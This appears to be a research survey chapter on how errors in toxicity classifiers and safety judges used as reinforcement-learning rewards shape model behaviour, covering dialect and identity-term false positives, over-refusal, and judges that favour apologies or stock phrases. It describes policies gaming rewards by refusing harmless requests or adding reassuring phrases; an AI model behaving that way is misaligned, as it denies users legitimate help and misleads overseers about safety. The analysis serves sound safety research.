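Zhu and Kang present the strongest case that the amount of error matters too. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they rechecked a set of mathematics problems whose labels earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. The labels were a model's own answers, and 16.4% of them were correct. With those removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on the wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than when the reward only checked that the answer was in a box.

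The loss also grew steadily with the share of these wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop" in which the wrong labels matched mistakes the model already tended to make. The model therefore earned 149% more reward than with correct labels and had less incentive to explore other answers.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 examples pairing a question with a database query needed correcting. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals instead of the corrected versions. A method designed to compensate for random errors did not reliably help, and neither did four other changes to the algorithm on the mathematics problems. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*,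 report a similar failure in simulated control tasks. When the errors depended on features of the behaviour, a leading method for handling noisy preferences usually did worse than one with no correction.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with the studies that found training robust to noise by pointing out that random flips have no pattern, while Zhu and Kang's wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes. This seems right, since predictions based on J, which assume random errors, don't match Zhu and Kang's results. When every label is wrong, a correct answer never earns a reward and some wrong answers do, so J is below zero and the random-error theory predicts collapse. But the model ended up better than it started when it had one attempt per problem. Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as labels, for which J is close to zero and the theory predicts only drift, but that model's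 accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

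## What happened when models were optimised against toxicity classifiers?

Toxicity classifiers make errors that correlate with particular words, topics and dialects, and researchers have tuned language models against these classifiers for years. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) is the closest study to the case where most flags are wrong, because human raters judged the text that a classifier still flagged after detoxification.

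The researchers started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three ways of making it less toxic. First, they filtered the training data. They scored every document from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API and trained new models without those scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest limit removed 78% of the documents. Second, they filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and they kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity or, if none scored that low, the lowest-scoring one. Third, they tried PPLM, a steering method that uses a small classifier to shift the model's internal activations towards less toxic text as it writes.

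None of these methods is reinforcement learning. Filtering the training data doesn't penalize a model for its own outputs, and the other two methods leave the model's weights unchanged. The experiments can show which outputs a classifier still flags once toxicity is rare, but not how a policy changes when it is updated on every flag.

Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 short continuations per prompt and counted how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

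| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

### What people made of the remaining flags

A random sample of the detoxified output would have contained hardly any high-scoring continuations, so Welbl and colleagues oversampled them. They picked 300 longer continuations for each version of the model, about 30% scoring above 0.5, and at least three people rated each one. They then weighted the ratings to undo the oversampling and estimate the toxicity of ordinary output.

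Human toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the classifier's scores, so the methods did remove real toxicity. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average rating (where 1 means toxic) fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for those in white-aligned English. With 100 samples per setting, the standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

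High toxicity scores became much less reliable after strong detoxification. Raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be false positives, although only three of the rated samples scored that high across all three methods combined. Precision should fall when harm becomes rare, and here it fell with a widely used classifier and real model output.

Many of the flagged outputs shared certain words. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5, so an output with the word was about six times as likely to be flagged as an average one. For the model with the strictest training filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of the outputs above 0.5. The share with "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The model may not have used these words more often, because filtering removed much of the truly toxic output and so left wrongly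 flagged text as a larger share of the outputs above 0.5.

One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged continuations as a rough check and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false positives and 34% to be unclear.

Some false positives seem to have come from fragments of words. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring outputs from a model with both filters, and most are harmless. Five are passages about things like pale ale, truffle oil and the double bass that contain "spiciness", "spiciest", "spiccato" or "spiculatus", which all begin with the letters of an ethnic slur. Welbl and colleagues don't comment on the spelling, but it is a likely cause of the high scores.

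### How hard would reinforcement learning push against one word?

The earlier comparison between a harmless feature and harm gives a rough answer. The push against any behaviour can be written as

$$\text{push} = q\,(s-w)$$

where q is the flag rate, s is the behaviour's share of flagged responses and w is its share of all responses. Suppose reinforcement learning had continued from the strictly filtered model, with a flag for every score above 0.5, and "gay" still appeared in about 0.7% of outputs. The push against the word would be 0.295q. For toxicity itself, s is the precision. If at most half of the flags were correct, the push against toxicity would be no more than 0.5q. A single word would therefore face at least 59% as strong a push as all toxicity together.

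This estimate is rough. The two pushes overlap, because some of the text with the word was toxic, and the push against the word would be weaker where the prompt already made the word likely. But the estimate shows how a classifier can teach a policy to avoid a subject that hardly ever comes up.

### The cost in topics and dialects

The strictest training filter made the model worse at predicting text in general. Its loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to real text, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. The loss rose by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on those it scored as most toxic. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, but human raters' scores for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt stayed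 within four percentage points of the original model's.

Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the original model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions most for that group. The loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. A small rise in loss would not have ruled out such bias, because a filter can suppress a topic almost completely while barely changing the loss per token.

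Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2 medium. They tested steering, output filtering, further training on non-toxic text, and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Steering multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about 3 before detoxification to almost 400 at GeDi's strongest setting.

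Perplexity measures how well a model predicts other people's text, and a model that predicts a dialect badly might still use it in its own writing. So Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from GPT-2. Continuations of prompts in African American English were worse in topic, fluency and style than those of the other prompts. The biggest drop was in topic, because the detoxified models tended to change the subject.

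Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the classifiers' training data. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, as Sap and colleagues showed in 2019. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic examples. Dixon and colleagues documented the resulting false positives on identity terms in 2018. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English.

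Classifier scores can also mislead developers about which outputs need more work. After the strictest training filter, Perspective still flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of the others. Human raters found no such gap, so a developer who trusted the scores would have kept training against the dialect unnecessarily.

### Reinforcement learning with a toxicity reward

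In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 large with a reward based on the Perspective toxicity score. They used PPO and their own method, Quark, both with a KL penalty. Quark sorts sampled responses into five groups by reward, puts a marker for the group in front of each response, and trains the model to predict the text that follows each marker. To get less toxic text, the user supplies the marker for the best group.

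For 10,000 harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic according to Perspective fell from 52.0% to 4.4% with PPO and 3.5% with Quark. Human raters also judged Quark's output less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, in 21% of cases versus 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they chose each as less toxic in 12% of cases.

These policies may have reached the point where most flags are wrong. If all prompts were equally likely to draw a flag, Quark's result would mean the flag rate fell from 2.9% of responses to 0.14%. The true rates are higher, because some prompts draw far more flags than others. A flag rate of 0.14% would be well below the 1% false positive rate in the running example. For the rate to get that low, either Perspective makes very few mistakes on short continuations, or the policy learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective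 wrongly flags. Lu and colleagues did not have people label the responses that were still flagged, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They warn that their models inherit the API's biases.

Optimising harder made the output less varied. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best fifth of the responses, the chance of a toxic continuation on their validation prompts fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but their measure of variety in word pairs also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43.

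In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to remove the classifier's bias before training the policy. They trained their reward model to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation as well as toxicity, so that it would not confuse such mentions with toxicity. Its precision on held-out comments was 89%, compared with 83% for a version trained to recognise only toxicity. They then used the reward model to train the smallest GPT-2 with PPO. On toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 20 fell from 70% to 4%, as measured by Perspective, which had not supplied the reward.

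Faal and colleagues did not see most of the identity-related damage that Xu and colleagues found. Perplexity rose by less than 10% on prompts about men and women and fell slightly on prompts about each of four ethnic groups, but it rose by a third on prompts about religion. Faal and colleagues did not train a policy against the ordinary classifier for comparison, so the better reward model may not be the reason for the good results. They also had no human ratings.

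The paper's printed examples suggest another change that none of these measures would detect. In three of the five, the trained model changed the subject to business. GPT-2 completed "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with an insult, while the trained model went on to write about an adviser who was responsible for a team's budget. Five examples prove little, but a policy that moved every conversation to safe subjects would score well on toxicity and could also keep its perplexity low.

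Later experiments still rely mainly on automatic scores. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used Perspective as the reward and found that scoring each sentence separately reduced toxicity in fewer steps than scoring the whole response. Perspective was trained on online comments, not on the policy's outputs, where its error rates might be different. *RL-IF* (2026) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model against a hate-speech classifier and measured the result with a second classifier, to guard against tricks that work only on the first.

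*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) scored its final models with four classifiers, including the one that had supplied the reward. All four broadly agreed on which training methods reduced toxicity most. This makes it unlikely that the policies had only exploited a weakness in one classifier, but classifiers trained on similar comments can make the same mistakes about dialects and identity terms. Two of the four were trained on comments released by Jigsaw, as were the classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested.

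### Do newer classifiers make the same mistakes?

No one appears to have repeated Welbl and colleagues' ratings on a policy trained against a current guard model. The recent evidence is about the classifiers, and some of it is encouraging. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's toxicity labels for social media posts agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.53 between a language model and three human raters on 100 chat messages, close to the 0.55 among the raters themselves.

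Such agreement does not guarantee a low false positive rate. Half of the Twitch messages were toxic, and the sample was too small to reveal an error rate of 1% on harmless text. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) gives error rates for three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. All three wrongly called the same 4.3% of the non-toxic items toxic and missed the same 14.2% of the toxic ones. If 1 in 1,000 responses were toxic and a developer flagged only those that all three models called toxic, at most 2% of the flags would be correct.

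Automatic judges can also match people's overall preference but miss a distinction people make. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare two rewrites of each of 60 offensive texts. One rewrite changed only the harmful phrases, and the other could change the whole sentence. People preferred the freer rewrite for 26 of the 30 milder texts but were almost evenly split on the stronger ones. GPT-4o also preferred the freer rewrites overall, but its preference was equally strong for milder and stronger texts. Park studied rewriting rather than training, so this bears only indirectly on what a policy would learn. It suggests that a judge's overall agreement with people is weak evidence that it agrees with them on each kind of text.

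*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on identity terms. They ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one older toxicity filter had flagged. The table shows the share of these sentences that each guard flagged, by the group mentioned.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
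| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The Qwen Team used the Qwen3Guard family of guards as a training reward. Qwen3Guard's verdicts, like MD-Judge's, agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.5) with a list of banned sexual words applied without regard to context.

These differences may not all be errors, because web sentences about women or transgender people may be pornographic more often. However, two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard had flagged. The false positive rate on a policy's responses could be much lower, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove each text from a training set, not whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Still, guards from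 three developers with different safety rules all flagged the same groups more often, which fits the older findings about identity terms.

Other errors depend on vocabulary and on the task. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, rewrote test prompts for fields such as finance and chemical engineering, and Perspective then flagged the models' responses less often. They suspect that technical vocabulary hides toxicity from the classifier, although the responses may also have been less toxic. Most pairs of the four classifiers tested agreed only slightly on the same responses, with a kappa below 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because one classifier detects refusals and another detects hate speech. Policies trained against different classifiers could therefore learn quite different behaviour.

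The newer evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models of the kind used to train chatbots on human preferences. When software translated the test texts into African American English, the models' accuracy at picking the better response fell by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 gave the translations lower scores than the originals. The translation may explain part of this, since speakers of the dialect had rated the software's output as only moderately natural. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. A policy could therefore drift towards or away from the dialect, depending on which reward model the developer chose.

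## Why can refusals and stock phrases earn the highest reward?

A policy that learns to avoid one wrongly flagged word can still draw flags for others. Refusing avoids nearly all of these flags at once because it gives the classifier almost nothing to flag. Stock phrases, such as an apology or advice to see a doctor, can also raise the reward if they make a judge rate the surrounding text as safer.

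Suppose the classifier in the running example never flags a refusal and keeps its usual error rates on answers. If a flagged response earns a reward of 0 and any other response earns 1, three policies would earn the following average rewards.

| Policy | Perfect classifier | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers, 1 answer in 1,000 harmful | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Always answers, never harmfully | 1 | 0.99 |
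| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect classifier, the useful harmless policy and the one that refuses everything earn the same reward. False positives make refusing everything earn more. A policy that moves from the first row to the last gains about 0.011 in reward, and only 0.0009 of that comes from doing less harm.

A policy that already refuses sometimes can move towards always refusing in small steps. Suppose it refuses a tenth of the time on every prompt. By the earlier formula, the push towards refusing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0109, or about 0.0010, slightly more than the push of 0.0008 against harm. Once it refuses half the time, the push towards refusing has nearly tripled, and the push against harm has almost halved because the policy gives fewer answers that could be harmful. If the classifier's errors were random, so that it flagged refusals as often as harmless answers, the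 push towards refusing would be about twelve times weaker.

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* experiment that raised refusals to 96.6%, every training prompt came from a harmful category, so the model could have learned to refuse from correct flags alone. The run shows what can happen when refusals aren't penalized, but not how much false positives contributed.

The version that refused 5.3% of the time had a reward that made refusals expensive. If u is the helpfulness score from a separate reward model, that reward was

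$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,u) & \text{if the guard finds the reasoning or answer unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,u) & \text{if the response is a refusal}\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer with u = 0 that the guard flags with probability f earns −10f on average. A refusal earns −5 at best, so refusing earns more only if the guard would flag the answer more than half the time. Scattered false positives are therefore too rare to make refusing more rewarding than giving a harmless answer, but refusing can earn more on a topic where the guard flags nearly everything.

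Many developers also mix in harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones to keep the policy from collapsing into strict refusals. They report that current reasoning-based safety training only partly reduces the refusal of harmless requests, known as over-refusal. In a design like theirs, a harmless question mislabeled as harmful gets no helpfulness reward, so the policy still loses no reward by refusing it.

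### Why some models kept answering

Ball and Haupt trained four models with and without a helpfulness term, and only the smallest collapsed into refusals. Their reward comes from a model of a chatbot whose output passes through a filter. Let g be the probability of harm according to the guard, and let κ be the cost of blocking a safe response. The value of a response is then

$$\begin{cases}u-g & \text{if the filter shows it}\\ -\kappa(1-g) & \text{if the filter blocks it}\end{cases}$$

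For a given level of helpfulness, the reward is meant to be lowest near the guard's threshold, where the guard is most likely to be wrong. The paper therefore defines the reward as u − g when g is below one half and u + g otherwise, where u is helpfulness and g is the guard's estimated probability of harm. As printed, this formula gives a response that the guard is certain is harmful one point more than an equally helpful response that it is certain is safe, because a constant was dropped from only one of the two cases.

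The reward without a helpfulness term doesn't have this imbalance. It equals −g when g is below one half and −(1−g) when g is above, so it reaches its maximum of zero at both g = 0 and g = 1. Unlike an ordinary penalty for flags, this reward doesn't penalize a confident false positive.

Ball and Haupt used Llama Guard 2 as the guard and trained on 7,880 prompts, 3,000 of them ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3, with the filter in place. The next table shows the results of training on the guard signal alone, and how many of each original model's responses the filter blocked in a test with 1,000 prompts.

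| Model | Helpfulness before → after | Harm before → after | Blocked before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 1.40 | 0.27 → 0.01 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.67 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.80 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 33 |

The 0.5B model ended up refusing almost everything. (In the paper's text, the model that collapsed is the 7B, but the table and a remark about "the small model" both indicate that it was the 0.5B.) With the helpfulness term, the same model's helpfulness rose to 2.26, while its harm score fell only to 0.17.

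Ball and Haupt suggest that the 0.5B model lacked the capacity to optimize the reward in any other way. A simpler explanation, consistent with the last column, is that the smallest model had the most to gain from refusing. Most of the larger models' text already passed the filter, so they had less reward to gain by changing. They also trained with a KL penalty, which penalizes refusing everything. The 4B model in the Qwen experiment did collapse, but it trained only on harmful prompts, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of the prompts.

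These results are evidence against the idea that a policy will always end up refusing if nobody rewards helpfulness. They also fit the earlier arithmetic, because a 1% false positive rate gives a policy only a small incentive to refuse. Ball and Haupt trained for one pass through the prompts, so we don't yet know whether a small incentive would add up over a much longer run.

### When a limit on harm is too strict

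Some methods set a limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty, and false positives can make such a limit impossible to meet. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The policy has to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost c within a limit d. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, training maximizes

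$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r-\lambda\,(c-d)\,\big]$$

Here r is the helpfulness score, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much the cost counts. Dai and colleagues adjust λ as training goes on:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Suppose a developer uses the running example's classifier, counts each flag as a cost of 1, and allows flags on at most 0.5% of responses. Even when the model no longer produces harmful responses, the classifier still flags 1% of them. The average cost therefore stays 0.005 above the limit, and λ keeps rising. If λ starts at 1 and α is 0.04, the value Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, λ doubles after about 2,500 updates, again after another 1,250, and again after another 625.

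Dai and colleagues divide each policy update by 1 + λ, so the weight on helpfulness falls as λ grows, from one half when λ is 1 to one ninth when λ is 8. The policy can meet the limit only by halving the false positives. If the classifier never flags refusals, the policy could do this by refusing half of all requests or by avoiding the topics that draw half of the false positives.

Random errors did little lasting damage under a fixed penalty, but they are worse here. If the classifier flags 1% of all harmless text, including refusals, no policy can meet a limit of 0.5%. The multiplier then rises until the developer stops it, and the updates consist almost entirely of noise.

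A workable limit has to be high enough to allow for false positives. To tolerate a prevalence of 0.1%, the developer in this example would need a limit of 1.09%. The developer would have to know the false positive rate very precisely to set this limit, since a limit of 1.2% would allow more than twice as much harm.

Dai and colleagues did not run into this problem. They report that λ shrank once the policy met the limit, which kept training from sacrificing helpfulness for unnecessary safety. But harm was never very rare in their experiments. According to human raters, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. When they replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, weights of 5 or more made the policy safer but less helpful. A multiplier that rose too high would probably have the same effect.

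Their cost was also a score, positive for text that the cost model classified as harmful and negative for text it classified as harmless, so very safe responses could offset some false positives in the average. But the score could keep falling after a response was already harmless. In the last two rounds, the average cost had to be −3 or lower, well below zero. If the cost model gave lower scores to text with reassuring phrases, a policy could get closer to that limit by adding them to harmless answers. Dai and colleagues did not test whether such phrases lowered the score.

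### Judges that prefer an apology

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether superficial changes affect how language models judge safety. They gave 11 models 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related prompts and made five kinds of change, which they call artifacts: adding an apology at the start, citing a made-up source, ending with an offer of more help, rewording the response at greater length, and swapping the order of the pair.

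In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that differed only by an added apology, so the right verdict was a tie. Any harmful content was still there. In one example, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" came just before tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. Yet most judges rated the version with the apology as safer. The largest net preference for the apology was 97% or 98% (the paper gives both figures).

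In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then added the apology to all of one model's responses. The table gives the change in that model's win rate for seven of the judges, next to each judge's net preference for the apology in the first test.

| Judge | Preference between otherwise identical texts | Change in win rate between two models |
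|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | +39% | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The smaller shifts in the realistic test better indicate how an apology affects a comparison between two chatbots, but the test with near-identical texts may be more relevant to late safety training. When harm is rare, almost every group contains only harmless responses to the same prompt. The judge then has no real difference in safety to compare, and an apology could decide which response scores higher. In many training runs, however, the judge scores each response separately, and the study did not measure how an apology affects those scores.

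Apologies lowered win rates when Command R was the judge, so a policy trained against it would probably stop apologizing. The made-up source also lowered win rates, by up to 8 points, and did not clearly raise them with any judge. A policy could therefore learn to leave out references, although judges may score real ones differently. The offer of more help and the longer wording made almost no difference in the realistic test.

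Checking a judge against human ratings might not reveal these preferences. The judges agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those that agreed more often were not consistently less sensitive to artifacts. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was much less sensitive than most single judges but still favoured apologies. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have weaker or different preferences.

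### Stock phrases in laboratory models

Anthropic reported similar behavior in its own models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model compare pairs of responses against written principles. They trained a preference model on these comparisons and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. Policies trained for too long became too harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such questions. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

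Several changes seemed to help. Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles instead of one. When the judge reasoned step by step, its stated confidence was almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited it to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues judged these effects mostly by their impressions from reading the output, and did not measure how much each phrase raised the reward.

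Cautious phrases can also spread to questions that involve no danger. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a model trained on a "good for humanity" principle without helpfulness data. The model often began its answers with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to", which the paper treats as a sign of over-training. Before reinforcement learning, the model picked immortality when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power. Later in training, it answered the same question by recommending talking to family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counselors.

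OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a reward spreads a verbal habit, though the habit is unrelated to harm. It explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem.

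Responses using the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own responses as examples for later supervised training strengthened the habit.

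The same could happen with a safety phrase. If a judge gives higher scores to answers about poisons that include "please consult a professional", the phrase could spread to answers about cooking, even if the developer never uses a harm classifier on cooking questions. A test for refusals alone would miss it. OpenAI found the goblins partly because users complained and a safety researcher had noticed the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause.

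### Making an unnecessary refusal costly

OpenAI has used two reward designs that discourage unnecessary refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sorts prompts by whether the model should refuse or answer. A language-model grader then estimates whether simple statements about the response are true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user". The method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A refusal ranks among the worst responses if the model should answer the prompt, and a short refusal without moralizing ranks highest if it should refuse.

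This method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness. A model trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7, lower than the 95.8 of a model trained only for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over human feedback to fewer refusals of safe prompts.

The design depends on sorting the prompts correctly. An error caused by the prompt alone is fairly harmless with an ordinary guard under GRPO, but in this design it changes which response earns the highest reward. If the system puts a harmless question in the "refuse" category, the rules reward the refusal and penalize the helpful answer.

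Safe-completion training, a later method by Yuan and colleagues, avoids this problem by judging the response instead of the user's apparent intent. A bare refusal scores low, but a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives can score higher, because the helpfulness score also rewards indirect help.

False positives can still make refusing worthwhile. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9, and a false positive sets its safety score to 0. If this happens with probability f, the answer earns 0.9(1−f) on average. A bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns more only if f is above 89%, but a refusal that offers good alternatives and scores 0.4 earns more once f is above 56%. At the running example's 1%, answering is clearly better. On a topic that the grader always flags, any refusal that passes as safe earns more than an answer.

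Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that were otherwise trained alike. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The experiment supports rewarding helpfulness within safety rules, but it doesn't show how well the method withstands false positives, because Yuan and colleagues did not vary the grader's errors.

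### Refusals that the classifier did not cause

A model can refuse too much even if its harm classifier makes no mistakes, because sometimes the developer's rules require it, as OpenAI's old rules on illegal activity did. A more accurate classifier would not help in that case.

Human labels can have the same effect. In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses. Bai and colleagues think this produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", and that preference models trained on the data then rewarded evasion. Mu and colleagues report that, when ranking responses to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A reward model that reproduced these preferences perfectly would still teach the policy to evade questions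 or recite the hotline number.

Supervised training can cause over-refusal even without a classifier or reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. They split each safe response into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained models on different versions of these responses and tested them on XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives the share of these prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered properly.

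| Safe responses in the training data | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% |
| One of 15 different refusal statements, then rationale | 55% |
| Rationale alone | 71% |
| Rationale alone, naming the specific danger | 80% |

The model trained on rationales alone was nearly as safe as the one trained on full refusals. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set. In another, the rationale-only model complied with 6% and the full-refusal model with 2%.

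"Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the refusal statement, although it says nothing about safety. Apparently a fixed opening is enough to make the model link superficial features of a prompt with a refusal. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to responses to prompts containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Adding the statement to responses to prompts with other words left the figure at 88% to 90%. So a model can learn to react to "shoot" from about 51 training examples, even if a guard never wrongly flags the word.

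Measuring how often the model refuses just before reinforcement learning begins would partly separate the two causes, since supervised training usually comes first. But the causes can also reinforce each other, because false positives strengthen refusals more when the model has already learned to refuse from its training data. By the earlier formula, if a model refuses 20% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the same false positives push it towards refusing about 16 times as hard as they push a model that refuses 1% of them.

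## Does the policy learn to write shorter or longer?

A refusal is usually short, so a policy that refuses more often writes less on average. Suppose its answers are 500 tokens long and its refusals are 25. If refusals rise from 10% to 20% of responses, the average length falls from about 450 tokens to 405, even though the answers are no shorter.

Training can also change the length of the answers. Longer text gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake, which favours short answers. A classifier or a helpfulness model may also score answers of a certain length higher, and the original form of GRPO penalizes long responses less per token than short ones.

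### More text, more chances of a flag

Some guards check a response piece by piece and flag all of it if any piece looks harmful. If each segment of harmless text has the same chance a of a false positive, and the mistakes are independent, the guard flags a harmless response of n segments with probability

$$F(n)=1-(1-a)^n$$

With a = 0.2% per 100 tokens, the guard flags 0.4% of 200-token answers and 3.9% of 2,000-token answers. At 500 tokens the rate is 1%, the false positive rate in the running example. Although the mistakes are random for each segment, longer responses are systematically more likely to be flagged, and a developer who tested the guard only on short passages would miss this.

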